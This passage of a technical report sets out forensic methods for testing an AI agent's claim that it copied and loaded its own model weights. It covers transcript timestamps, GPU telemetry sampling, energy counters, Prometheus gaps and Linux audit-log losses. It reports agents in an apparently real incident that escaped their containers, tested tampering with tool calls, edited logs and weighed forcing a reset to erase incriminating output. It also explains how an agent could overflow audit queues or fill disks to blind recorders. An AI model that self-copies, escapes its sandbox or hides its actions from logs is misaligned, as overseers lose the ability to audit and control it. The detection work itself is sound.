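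The formula treats every message as taking the same amount of time, which METR acknowledges can cause errors when a few tool calls are very slow. A self-copy consists largely of slow tool calls. Suppose the agent in the example issued a command to copy a checkpoint in message 45, and the result came back eight minutes later as message 46. If the other steps took about six seconds each, the copy ran from 14:00:32 to 14:08:32. The formula would put it between 14:02:30 and 14:03:00, a span of only 30 seconds, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the copy did not match the file-access record. For slow commands, the limits set by the anchors are safer to use than the estimate, because everything between messages 40 and 60 must have happened between 14:00 and 14:10.

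METR tested the method in about 139,000 cases. In each, it removed one known time, estimated it from the surrounding anchors and compared the estimate with the true value.

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | about 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | about one minute |
| 99.8 percent of cases | within five minutes |
| Fifth-largest error | about 20 minutes |
| Largest error | about nine hours |

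These figures probably overstate how well the method works for the average action. METR could test it only where it had a known time to remove, and it included only cases with anchors on both sides that met a closeness requirement. Anchors tend to cluster, so if an agent checked the time 100 times in ten minutes and then not at all for three hours, nearly all of its test cases would come from those ten minutes. The test also left out the stretches before the first anchor and after the last. METR points out both weaknesses and says it would have been better to remove every known time in turn, regardless of its position, and compare it with the best estimate available without it. An investigator interested in one sparse stretch could also remove all the anchors within an hour of each test point to imitate the conditions there.

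METR also checked 20 actions against correct times that it requested from OpenAI. Ten were anchors, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten lay between anchors, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. This tests the interpolated times more directly, but ten cases are too few to rule out occasional large errors. Even if a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 percent of the time. METR warns that it developed the method quickly, found some faults in the program and expects there are others. It thinks most errors are fairly small but says that some estimates in sparse stretches, or near the start or end of a transcript, may be wrong by hours.

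Errors of this size were acceptable for METR's purpose, which was mostly to chart activity over several days. A typical error of 12 seconds would matter more for a small model that loads in 20 seconds, because the estimated time could easily put the tool call and the file read in the wrong order. An investigator should therefore ask for the original times before reconstructing any. OpenAI could evidently supply them for a sample of actions, although the transcripts it had shared did not include them.

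## Whether coarse sampling can catch the load and the inference

Exact times for every tool call would not help much if the GPU telemetry had only one reading a minute, because a copied model could answer a prompt and go idle again between two readings. Whether that activity shows up in the telemetry depends mainly on the sampling interval and on how much time each reading covers.

### From the GPU to the database

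On an NVIDIA GPU, most readings come from NVML, a library installed with the driver. The command-line tool nvidia-smi prints them on request. Data centres often run DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) to collect them continuously. An exporter publishes DCGM's readings at a web address, and a collector such as Prometheus fetches them and stores them in a database.

DCGM collects a measurement only if a program has requested it. According to NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches*, each request (a "watch") specifies the GPUs, the measurements, the interval and how long to keep the results. DCGM timestamps each value at collection and stores it in the machine's main memory. If two programs request the same measurement at different intervals, DCGM uses the shorter interval and the longer storage time.

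If an engineer's tool was requesting GPU power every second, DCGM may still hold one-second readings even though the database has only one every 30 seconds. DCGM discards readings that pass their storage limit and loses the rest when it exits, so an investigator should copy them before anyone restarts it. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* explains that the exporter normally runs DCGM inside its own process, in which case restarting the exporter also loses the readings.

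The exporter's default interval is 30 seconds, though operators can set a different one for particular measurements. When a collector polls the exporter, it returns the latest value DCGM has stored rather than taking a new reading. At the default interval, a collector that polls every 15 seconds will store each value about twice, making the data look more detailed than they are, while one that polls every minute will miss about half of the values.

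Sampling intervals vary widely in practice. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*, a guide for the benchmarking tool GenAI-Perf, calls the exporter's 30-second default too infrequent for detailed benchmarking and sets it to 33 milliseconds. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs every 100 milliseconds. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used one-second readings from an academic AI cluster and matched them to the scheduler's job records by time and GPU. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* page gives a default of 60 seconds for its monitoring agent.

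The configured sampling interval may also differ from the interval in the data. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early signs of GPU failure, the collector was set to sample every 60 seconds, but the median interval after filtering and alignment was 600 seconds. Sheinberg and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the finest interval that DCGM supports, so a series recorded every 33 milliseconds may contain many repeated values. An investigator should calculate the actual interval from the timestamps and check for runs of identical values in a measurement that normally fluctuates, such as power.

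### What "GPU utilisation" measures

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* page defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the past sample period during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were executing. It doesn't measure how much of the chip was in use. The sample period is between one-sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

An A100 GPU has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that carry out its calculations. A kernel that keeps only one SM busy can produce an nvidia-smi reading of 100 percent. Sheinberg and colleagues demonstrated this by running a 20-second loop on different numbers of SMs and comparing nvidia-smi's reading with DCGM's "SM activity". *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) defines SM activity as the fraction of time when at least one group of threads was active, averaged over all SMs.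 By that measure, one busy SM out of 108 gives a reading of just under 1 percent.

High utilisation is therefore evidence that the GPU was working, but not that it was running a large model. It is also unclear whether loading a model raises the figure, because loading is mostly copying data. Sheinberg and colleagues write that nvidia-smi also counts time when the GPU's copy hardware is active, whereas NVIDIA's definition mentions only kernels. An investigator could check by loading a model on the same type of GPU and watching the figure.

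The short sample period matters more for finding a brief reply. If the collector stores utilisation every 30 seconds, each reading covers at most the last second and doesn't reflect the other 29.

### Dating a load

A rise in memory use is easier to find because it lasts until the server stops. Even readings ten minutes apart will show it if the server stays up that long. But an agent might load a model, ask it one question and shut it down 20 seconds later. Readings every 30 seconds would miss that rise about one time in three.

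Sampling also limits how precisely an investigator can tell when the load began. Suppose memory in use is 2 gigabytes at 14:02:00 and 60 gigabytes at 14:02:30. The telemetry shows only that the rise happened between the two readings. If the transcript has a tool call at 14:02:10, the load could have started after the call or up to ten seconds before it. Uncertainty about the clocks widens the interval at both ends.

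To establish from the telemetry that memory use rose after the call, the investigator needs a reading taken after the call that still shows low use. If the rise begins *g* seconds after the call and readings come every *T* seconds, the chance of such a reading is *g*/*T*, capped at 1. If a server spends eight seconds importing libraries before it allocates GPU memory, a 30-second sampler has about a 27 percent chance of catching that low reading. Occasionally a reading falls during the load. Memory use of 12 gigabytes at 14:02:30 and 60 gigabytes at 14:03:00 would suggest that the load was under way at 14:02:30, although a separate, smaller allocation could look the same.

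### Catching a reply

A burst of inference is harder to catch because utilisation returns to its old level as soon as the reply is finished. Suppose a burst lasts *d* seconds and begins at a random time. The wait for the next reading is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* seconds, and the reading catches the burst if that wait is no longer than *d*. The probability of catching it is therefore

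*P* = min(1, *d*/*T*)

A 3-second reply sampled every 30 seconds has a 10 percent chance of appearing in the data.

| Sampling interval | Where it occurs | 1-second warm-up | 3-second reply | 30-second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Sheinberg and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 second | *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | Omnia default | 10% | 30% | 100% |
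| 30 seconds | NVIDIA exporter default | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Google Cloud default | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| 600 seconds | *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, median | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |

The formula treats each reading as a snapshot, so it slightly underestimates the chance of catching activity in utilisation readings. If a reading covers the previous second, one taken just after the reply ends will still include part of it. The 3-second reply would then show up in a series sampled every 30 seconds about 13 percent of the time, though some of those readings would be very low.

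NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf*, a guide to another benchmarking tool, includes sample output from an H100 answering 64 requests to a small model. Utilisation varied between 0 and 66 percent, but memory in use stayed at 92.70 gigabytes. (That is more than the 80 gigabytes in the card's name, so the example is not a reliable guide to memory sizes.) The run took about 45 seconds, long enough for an exporter on its default setting to have taken only one or two readings.

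A coarse sampler is more likely to catch at least one reply when there are more of them. If the agent sends 20 prompts at irregular times and each reply takes 3 seconds, a sampler that takes a reading every 30 seconds has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. But it will catch only two on average, and the chance of catching five or more is about 4 percent. Matching 20 prompts to 20 bursts would be strong evidence against coincidence, but that pattern is visible only with fine sampling.

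This calculation also works only if the timing is irregular. If the agent sends a prompt exactly once a minute and the sampler takes a reading every 30 seconds, each reply falls at the same point in the sampling cycle, so the sampler catches either all of the replies or none.

An investigator with coarse data should first identify the readings taken while the copy was supposedly generating a reply. Those readings should show a busy GPU. If one shows an idle GPU, that is evidence against the claim, provided the clocks are accurate enough to confirm that the reading fell during the reply. If no reading fell during a reply, the telemetry would show a flat line whether or not the account is true.

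### Counters and gauges

A counter does not need a reading at the right moment. The energy counter keeps adding while the GPU works, so the difference between two readings includes everything in between. Suppose a GPU draws 120 watts when idle and 380 watts when answering, which is close to the range in NVIDIA's AIPerf example. An idle 30-second interval adds 3,600 joules. An interval with a 3-second reply adds

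27 × 120 + 3 × 380 = 4,380 joules

or 22 percent more, wherever in the interval the reply falls. If the reply runs across a reading, two intervals share the extra energy.

The burst is harder to detect over longer intervals. The same reply would raise the total by 11 percent over one minute but by only 1 percent over ten minutes, and ordinary variation in idle power could easily mask that smaller increase. The counter also doesn't show when within the interval the GPU was busy, or whether it was busy once for three seconds or three times for one second each. A gauge with the same sampling interval is just as poor at timing a burst, and it is much more likely to miss one.

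*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on the difference between two energy counter readings, because NVML's power figure is a one-second average and too slow to separate short periods of token generation from the pauses around them. The researchers also read the power figure every 50 milliseconds, but only as a smoothed check.

The energy counter can measure an event only if someone saved a reading beforehand, because a later reading alone gives the total since the driver loaded. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the cost of training, also reports that NVIDIA's workstation and consumer cards lack the counter, which its data-centre GPUs have. The researchers found it on their university's Blackwell server cards only by querying NVML directly, because nvidia-smi's list of fields had indicated that it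 was absent. An investigator should make the same query before ruling out energy data.

Some measurements that monitoring software labels as gauges cover the whole interval. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes one from NVIDIA's GPUs. The hardware counts the cycles in which the Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active, then divides by all the cycles in the collection window. But the clock frequency that DCGM reports alongside it is a snapshot, even though the frequency can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. The Tensor Core column can therefore record a short reply that the clock column in the same file misses.

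| Measurement | Time covered by one reading | Likely trace of a 3-second reply, sampled every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | The moment of the reading | None, if the server had already reserved the memory |
| GPU utilisation from NVML | Up to the last second | Usually none |
| Power, as a one-second average | The last second | Usually none |
| Tensor Core activity | The whole collection window | A small rise |
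| Energy counter | All time since the previous reading | A larger increase than in an idle interval |

### The RWTH Aachen comparison

In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University (2026) compared sampled and counter-based measurements on working machines. They tested GPM, a part of NVML that works on NVIDIA's Hopper and later GPUs. Monitoring software requests a GPM sample at the start and end of an interval, and NVML calculates averages from counters that ran the whole time. The two samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, but they can be much further apart without missing a burst.

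The team collected data every minute for four weeks from 52 machines with four H100s each. It calculated each GPU's power from the energy counter, then checked how closely different measures of activity followed it. Ordinary utilisation from nvidia-smi correlated with power at *r* = 0.79, and GPM's version at *r* = 0.86. In a linear fit, these measures account for about 62 and 74 percent of the variation in power (*r*²). GPM's SM utilisation had the strongest correlation, at *r* = 0.95.

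This advantage is smaller than one might expect from the argument for counters. Many jobs on a research cluster run steadily for hours, and for those jobs a one-second snapshot represents the whole minute fairly well. Nvidia-smi also rounds utilisation to whole percentages, which may explain part of the difference. The study did not count how many short bursts each method missed, so its correlations can't be converted into detection rates.

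A small test in the backup slides is closer to an investigator's problem. The researchers ran a workload on one GPU for 46 seconds, starting at 17:18:12, while nvidia-smi recorded PCIe traffic every 90 seconds. The sampled columns contained only zeros and a single 1. The counter-based columns had values of 13 and 22 for the two directions, but nvidia-smi printed them one interval late, at 17:21:07 instead of 17:19:36.

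Reading those times literally would place the transfer after 17:19:36, when the workload had already finished. So a counter can catch a model load that sampling misses, but the software that reads the counter can still put the load in the wrong interval. Running a transfer at a known time, with the same software and settings, would reveal the delay.

Counter-based percentages can also misrepresent how long a burst lasted. Wassermann and colleagues noticed that SM utilisation sometimes exceeded GPU utilisation, which seemed impossible. They found that this happened because SM utilisation is a share of clock cycles, and the clock slows when the GPU is idle. Suppose all the SMs work for 3 seconds at 1,980 megahertz, and the clock then drops to 345 megahertz for the remaining 57 seconds of a minute. The burst is 5 percent of the time but 23 percent of the cycles. The distortion disappears if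 the clock stays fast between requests, as it did in NVIDIA's AIPerf example.

The team developed a correction for clock speed and tested it against Nsight Compute, a detailed NVIDIA profiler whose figures covered the time when kernels were running. GPM's raw SM utilisation differed from the profiler's figures by 28 percentage points on average, and the corrected utilisation differed by about 2. An investigator needs the correction to compare the burst's length with the reply's length, but not to tell whether the GPU was active.

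### Power readings that cover part of the time

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) of the University of Oxford found another weakness in power readings. They tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations by running a program that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate. On the GPUs they could physically reach, they also compared nvidia-smi's readings with those of an external meter.

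On the A100 and H100, nvidia-smi produced a new reading about every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged power over only 25 of those milliseconds, so power use in the other 75 had no effect on it. In one test, an A100 ran the same kernel four times in 325 milliseconds, and the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Across nine realistic workloads on an A100 and an RTX 3090, the simplest way of calculating energy from nvidia-smi readings was wrong by 39 percent on average. Repeating each workload, adding short delays and correcting for lag reduced the error to 5 percent. Only the correction for lag is possible once an event is over.

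The period each reading covers also depends on the driver. On most Ampere and Ada GPUs, older drivers reported average power over the previous second. Drivers released from 2023 onwards offer separate "average" and "instant" readings, and the instant reading covers 100 milliseconds on those cards. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that the default option averaged over one second and the instant option over 25 milliseconds. The A100 used a 25-millisecond window with every driver they tested. On the newer GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, the instant reading covered 20 of every 100 milliseconds and included the CPU's power, so work on the CPU could look like work on the GPU.

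Later studies describe similar behavior. *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) cites NVIDIA's documentation that power readings are one-second averages on Ampere and newer GPUs, except those with the A100's chip. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, notes that even the instant readings update only about ten times a second. The Oxford tests covered GPUs only up to the Hopper generation, so applying their figures to Blackwell GPUs would require a new test.

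The unmeasured 75 milliseconds matter little for a reply that lasts several seconds. A 3-second reply spans about 30 of the 25-millisecond windows, and if the software saves every reading, some will almost certainly show raised power. Storing only one reading every 30 seconds loses far more information than the sensor's gaps do. The one-second average is a bigger problem when timing matters, because it rises gradually after the work starts and falls gradually after it ends.

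It is less clear whether the energy counter has the same blind spots. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that simple use of the counter is unreliable on the A100 and H100, and cites the Oxford study by Yang and colleagues. But that study tested power readings from nvidia-smi and calculated energy from them instead of reading the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats the counter as exact for its purpose, though without an external check. An investigator can reasonably use the counter to show that a GPU did more work in one interval than in others, but should not rely on it to calculate how many tokens the model produced.

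### How averaging erases or moves a burst

A burst that the sampler caught may still disappear in storage. Databases often save space by downsampling, which replaces old readings with one value for each longer block of time. Suppose the collector stored utilisation every 10 seconds and recorded a single reading of 95 percent during a reply, with zeros before and after. The average would be about 16 percent over that minute, 3 percent over five minutes, and 0.3 percent over an hour, which looks like an idle GPU.

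Other ways of downsampling cause different errors. A database that keeps only the last reading in each block will lose the burst unless the burst came last. One that keeps the maximum preserves the 95 percent reading but not its time. If it labels each five-minute block with its starting time, a burst at 14:04:50 will appear at 14:00:00. A tool call at 14:04:40 would then seem to have come more than four minutes after the activity it caused.

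Averaging distorts memory readings as well. If memory use jumps from 2 to 60 gigabytes three minutes into a five-minute block, the average for the block is about 25 gigabytes, which the GPU never held. The series would look like one model loading and then another. An investigator should therefore ask for the original readings, or for the downsampling rules if those readings no longer exist. The investigator should be just as careful with charts, because a dashboard showing a whole week may draw only one point for every ten minutes, even when the database holds many more.

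Storage gives operators an understandable reason to downsample. Sheinberg and colleagues' tool used less than 1 percent of one processor core, but it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a day on each machine, or nearly 50 terabytes a year across their 89 machines. Keeping the fine readings for a few weeks and a coarser copy for longer would take much less space. The coarse copy should include the energy counter's actual readings rather than averages of them, because the difference between two consecutive hourly readings still includes the energy used by every burst in that hour.

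## What a missing interval allows an investigator to conclude

The energy counter covers the time between two readings only if both readings exist and the counter kept running. Collectors sometimes stop for minutes or hours, and agent transcripts and file-access records have gaps too. When the records from the time of an alleged self-copy are empty, the investigator has to find out whether the machine was idle or the recorder had stopped.

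### Zeros, old values and empty intervals

Suppose a chart of GPU utilisation shows no activity between 14:00 and 14:20. The GPU may have been idle, with the collector storing a zero every 30 seconds. The collector may also have failed and stored nothing, or a hung program may have kept returning an old reading of zero. Someone may have deleted the readings later. These cases can look the same because some dashboards draw missing values as zeros or join the readings on either side with a straight line.

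Prometheus can hide short gaps even without such settings. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, a query for a given moment returns the newest reading from the previous five minutes, unless the operator has changed that period. To keep old values from lingering, Prometheus adds a hidden "stale" marker when a measurement stops arriving. Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?* describes a measurement that is 7 at 0 seconds, absent at 10 seconds and 9 at 20 seconds. A query for any moment from 10 seconds until just before 20 returns nothing, but an average over the whole period ignores the marker and uses only the 7 and the 9. An hourly average may therefore come from only a few minutes of data.

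If one attempt to fetch a machine's measurements (a scrape) fails, Prometheus marks all of them as stale. But if Prometheus itself crashes, it cannot write these markers, and the last value persists for up to five minutes. Teja (2022), in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors*, shut Prometheus down and saw a gap in the graphs only when the outage lasted more than five minutes. A GPU that was idle at the last reading would appear idle throughout a four-minute outage, which is long enough for a small model to load, answer a prompt and exit. Exporters that put their own timestamps on readings can cause the same problem when they stop reporting a measurement.

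The investigator can avoid this by querying Prometheus for the stored readings and their times instead of a value for each point on a chart. The investigator can also check the "up" series, in which Prometheus stores a 1 for each successful scrape and a 0 for each failed one.

| What happened | Stored readings | Value of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU was idle | A zero at every interval | 1 |
| The scrape failed | None from that machine | 0 |
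| The exporter answered but left out the GPU | None for that GPU, though others continue | 1 |
| Prometheus was down | None from any machine it monitors | Missing |
| The exporter repeated an old value | The same number at every interval | 1 |
| Someone deleted the readings | None for whatever the person deleted | Unchanged, unless the person deleted it too |

A repeated zero is the hardest of these to recognise, because an idle GPU produces the same series. Power is a better measurement to check, since an idle GPU's power normally fluctuates a little and never falls to zero while the GPU is on. Stale markers do not explain missing history, because marking a series stale leaves its old values in the database, as a reply in *Some questions about `stale` series data* (2020) points out.

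### Lost events in the Linux audit log

File-access records on Linux often come from the kernel's audit system, which can log each time a program opens a chosen file. The kernel puts the records in a queue, and a background program called auditd writes them to disk. The queue holds 64 records by default, and Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that a burst of activity can overrun it. Starting a model server could produce such a burst if the audit rules cover every file, because the server opens many libraries before the checkpoint.

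An administrator can check for losses with the command "auditctl -s". The Linux manual's *auditctl(8)* explains that the "lost" figure in the output counts records that the kernel discarded because the queue overflowed, and that a process ID of 0 means auditd is not running. The "lost" figure is a running total without timestamps. If it stands at 200, all 200 losses may have occurred at start-up, when events pile up before auditd is ready, or during the alleged load. Saved readings from before and after the load would show how many occurred between them. The kernel's messages may also help, because by default it prints a warning when it cannot keep up.

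A log can be incomplete even when no event number is missing. In 2020 a user reported that his machine showed between 119 and 330 lost records after each restart, although the 515 events in his log were numbered from 1 to 515 without a gap. In *lost events on boot*, Briggs (2020), a Red Hat kernel engineer, replied that the kernel sometimes discards an event before numbering it. The lost count can also be too high on old kernels like this user's, because versions before 4.10 counted some records as lost and then delivered them anyway.

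Administrators can reset the lost figure to zero, but under the change proposed in *[PATCH V4] audit*, the kernel sends auditd a record of the reset that includes the old total. Administrators can also switch auditing off, unless someone has locked the settings. If the settings are locked, the kernel refuses and logs any attempt to change them until the machine restarts.

### Why recorders stop

| Cause | What disappears | What often survives |
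|---|---|---|
| Collector timeout | One machine's telemetry, for one or more intervals | A 0 in "up"; slower scrapes beforehand |
| GPU driver restart | GPU telemetry, and the energy counter's old total | Kernel messages; CPU and disk measurements |
| Host reboot | All telemetry and logging during the restart | A new boot ID and a short uptime |
| Container reset | Files in the container and perhaps part of the transcript | The host's logs; the container's new start time |
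| Log rotation | The oldest entries | Newer entries; backups |
| Overload | Some entries from a busy period | The lost figure; kernel warnings |
| Deletion | Whatever the person or agent chose | Copies on other machines |

The audit log can lose records while auditd is still running. The Linux manual's *auditd.conf(5)* describes a "suspend" option, under which auditd stops writing to disk when space runs low, but its process ID still looks normal. Under another option, "rotate", auditd deletes the oldest logs to make room. An agent that copies several hundred gigabytes of weights onto the same disk could trigger either option and unintentionally lose the record of its own copying.

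An investigator should expect more telemetry gaps around a real model load than in a typical quiet hour. Loading a large model puts heavy demands on the processor, disk and host memory, and the exporter needs some of the same resources to answer a scrape on time. A model too large for the machine may also crash the server or, occasionally, the whole host.

A GPU failure can remove the measurements that would have shown it. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* examined cases at a computing centre in Göttingen in which a GPU had "fallen off the bus", meaning that the machine could no longer communicate with it. Temperature, power and utilisation often looked normal until the failure, and then some or all of the GPU measurements vanished. The machine could still answer scrapes and report its CPU load, so checking that it was online would not have revealed the problem. Listing the GPUs with nvidia-smi often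 timed out after such a failure.

The operators' list of incidents gave only a day for each failure, sometimes the day someone noticed it. To find more exact times, the researchers looked for a sharp fall in the number of measurements that each scrape returned. The scrapes were ten minutes apart, so the times are approximate. One failure listed under 17 February 2025 had begun at about 12:50 the day before. On 12 June 2025, GPU telemetry vanished at about 07:30, many hours before the centre's health check detected the problem.

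In all five failures of this type that the researchers could analyse, GPU measurements disappeared at or just after the time calculated for the failure. The method partly guarantees this result, because the calculated time was the moment when the number of measurements fell. The result still shows that investigators can date a failure from when measurements stop arriving, even if every earlier value looked normal.

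In the study, researchers matched 69 GPU incidents of all types but could process only 15, because the prepared archives for the other 54 were missing. They describe the 15 as the complete archives obtained so far, so some of the other data may still exist. But if severe failures were more likely to leave incomplete archives, the 15 would give a misleading picture of how GPUs usually fail. An investigator who receives no telemetry for an alleged load should likewise ask whether the collector never stored it or nobody has exported it yet.

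### Activity missing from METR's transcripts

METR estimated how much agent activity was missing from its transcripts of the OpenAI incident because of container resets. It could estimate the length of some resets fairly confidently, and it assumed the others were similar. This gave a loss of 7.5 percent of the agents' running time after they found the message board. METR thought that figure was too high and settled on 3 to 4 percent, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

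The messages that METR traced give a more direct view of these losses. In its sample of 100, two messages came from a stretch of activity that a reset had removed from the transcript. Both were the work of one agent, which later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Three others appeared on the board after the writer's transcript had ended, by 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours. (METR's breakdown of the sample adds up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice.)

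The latest of these came from a background process that posted a message whenever tar, a program that bundles files, ran in the container. METR thinks the agent was probably still working and that the end of its transcript is missing, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. In either case, an agent copying itself could start a model server in the background and reach the end of its transcript while the server was still loading, so the investigator should keep searching the telemetry for some hours after the last message.

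### How much silence counts

Finding no trace of an event is evidence against it only if the recorder would probably have caught it. The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. After a search finds nothing,

new odds = old odds × *P*(no trace if it happened) / *P*(no trace if it did not happen)

Suppose a working recorder records 90 percent of model loads and never reports one that did not occur. The probability of finding no trace is 0.1 if there was a load and 1 if there was not, so finding no trace cuts the odds of a load tenfold. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. During a gap the recorder records nothing, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change.

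Often the gap covers only part of the period in question. If the load was equally likely to happen at any time in an hour and the recorder was down for 12 minutes, there is an 80 percent chance that the recorder was running when the load happened. If it detects 90 percent of loads while running, it would have detected 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of such loads. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that a load happened by 0.28, a reduction of less than fourfold.

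The catch rate also depends on the type of event. If a sampler that takes a reading every 30 seconds recorded no activity, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a server ran all afternoon, but almost no evidence against the claim that the model answered one question.

The investigator needs evidence that the recorder was on. Regular entries, such as those from a scheduled job that opens the same file every minute, are ideal evidence. Agents in the OpenAI incident used the same idea to study container resets. One set up a process that posted regular updates to the message board, so the others could tell from the last update when its container had reset.

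A gap leaves the odds of an event unchanged only if the gap was equally likely whether or not the event happened. If loading this model interrupted the collector 5 percent of the time, and the same kind of gap occurred in 1 percent of comparable periods without a load, the gap would raise the odds that the model was loaded fivefold. These figures are invented, but the investigator could estimate real ones by loading the same checkpoint many times on a similar machine and counting the interruptions. Without such a test, it would be wrong to treat the gap as support for the agent's account.

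### Working inward from the edges

The readings on either side of a gap can limit what happened inside it. Suppose GPU telemetry is missing for 20 minutes, and the energy counter rose by 149,200 joules over that time. A GPU that draws 120 watts when idle would have used

1,200 × 120 = 144,000 joules

which leaves 5,200 joules to explain. If the GPU draws 380 watts when answering, or 260 watts more than when idle, the excess is enough for 20 seconds of inference.

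Small errors in the idle power figure matter over such a long interval. If the true figure were 115 watts, the excess would be 11,200 joules, or about 42 seconds of inference. If it were 125 watts, the GPU would have used slightly less energy than expected, and there would be no sign of inference. The counter therefore cannot prove that the model answered a prompt during this gap, but it can rule out that the GPU spent ten minutes generating text at 380 watts.

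Transfer counters can also show the most data that could have been loaded onto the GPU. If the total bytes the GPU received over PCIe rose by only 2 gigabytes during the gap, nobody loaded a 16-gigabyte model by that route. This works only if the monitoring software stored a running total rather than a transfer rate. A network counter can likewise show the most data an agent could have copied to another machine.

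This method fails if a counter returned to zero during the gap, as the energy counter does when the driver reloads. Suppose it read 5,000,000 joules before the gap and 40,000 afterwards. The second reading covers only the time since the reload, so the energy used between the last reading before the gap and the reload is unknown. However, the second reading can help date the reload. A GPU that draws at least 120 watts uses 40,000 joules in about 333 seconds or less, so the driver reloaded less than six minutes before the first reading after the gap.

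A counter reset is easy to miss if the old total was small and the new count had passed it by the next reading. The difference between the readings then looks normal but is too low. Prometheus can detect a reset only when the stored values fall, so its "increase" function would miss this one too. When the values do fall, the function treats the counter as having restarted from zero, but it still leaves out whatever accumulated between the last reading before the reset and the reset itself. Before relying on a difference, the investigator should check that neither the machine nor the driver restarted between the readings.

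If the machine has been up for three days, a reboot did not cause a gap this morning. If a model server was running when telemetry resumed, its start time shows whether it started during the gap. If GPU memory use was equally low just before and just after the gap, any model loaded during the gap was probably no longer in memory when it ended. The gap must also be long enough for the suspected activity. The Llama model with 3 billion weights that Kabakibo and colleagues timed took about 20 seconds to become ready, so its whole start-up could not fit within a 15-second gap on a similar machine.

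Measurements that continued through the gap may show what was happening around its start. In the Göttingen study, the machine's available host memory rose by about 112 gigabytes near the time of the 12 June failure. The researchers suggest that such changes may occur when a job fails along with the GPU and releases its memory. Other machines may also have useful records, such as a storage server's log of who fetched the checkpoint or a network switch's traffic counts.

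### Concealment or ordinary failure

Concealment and ordinary failure usually leave different traces, even when a gap looks suspicious because it covers exactly the minutes of an alleged self-copy. If Prometheus failed, telemetry from every machine it monitored should stop at the same time. If the GPU driver crashed, the kernel probably logged an error and the CPU measurements continued. If someone switched off auditing on one machine, the GPU telemetry should be intact. Switching off a recorder only prevents later events from being recorded, but an agent with administrator rights can also delete entries logged before it gained those rights.

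An investigator can also compare a gap with how often and when other gaps occurred. METR estimates that a random moment of activity in its transcripts had roughly a one in 30 chance of being lost to a reset. The resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones around midnight on 10 July. A gap that began during one of these waves was probably also caused by a reset, but a gap that affected one agent when no others had gaps would need more explanation.

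An investigator can test a suspected cause of the resets by checking whether the two coincide. The agents first blamed memory errors, but dropped the idea when several of them reported resets without heavy memory use. METR made a similar check after an agent warned others to stop a risky experiment with their tool calls. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This makes the experiment a plausible cause, though METR did not confirm it.

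An agent can also cause a gap without intending to hide anything. METR found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets resulted from agents breaking out of their containers and testing ways to tamper with tool calls. One agent considered triggering a reset to remove incriminating output from its transcript, but METR saw no sign that any agent succeeded in causing one deliberately. A gap with an ordinary technical cause could still be intentional, because an agent with enough access could fill the disk until auditd stopped writing, or open files so quickly that the audit queue overflowed.

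The best test for deletion is to compare the log with a second copy. Agents in the OpenAI incident often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had saved them. If a copy on another machine has entries for the missing minutes and the local log does not, the recorder was working at the time and the local entries disappeared later. Log rotation could explain this if the missing entries were the oldest in the log, but not if older entries are still in place.

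## Whether a file read and a memory rise point to this model

Even complete records can mislead an investigator. Suppose an agent says it loaded a copied checkpoint at 14:02, and the records for the next few minutes show that a program opened the file, GPU memory filled and the GPU became busy. A backup program could have opened the file while another user's server filled the memory. The investigator has to work out what else could have produced each entry and whether those alternatives would have left different traces.

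### What an access time records

Linux keeps an access time for each file, but on most systems this doesn't reliably show when a program last read the file. Saving a new time after every read would keep disks constantly busy, so Linux normally uses a setting called relatime. Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization* explains that this setting saves a new access time only if the file has changed since the last saved time or if that time is old enough. A kernel change by Matthew Garrett sets the required age at 24 hours.

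Suppose an agent finishes copying a checkpoint at 13:50, computes its checksum at 13:52 and loads it at 14:02. The checksum is the first read since the file changed, so Linux saves 13:52 as the access time. The later load does not change it. An investigator who took 13:52 for the time of the load would think the agent's account was wrong by ten minutes. If a backup program reads the file at 15:00 the next day, Linux replaces 13:52 with the time of the backup, erasing the only trace of the agent's reads.

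The original checkpoint has a similar problem. If a nightly backup updated its access time at 03:00, the agent's read at 13:40 would not change it, so an old access time is poor evidence that nobody has read the file since.

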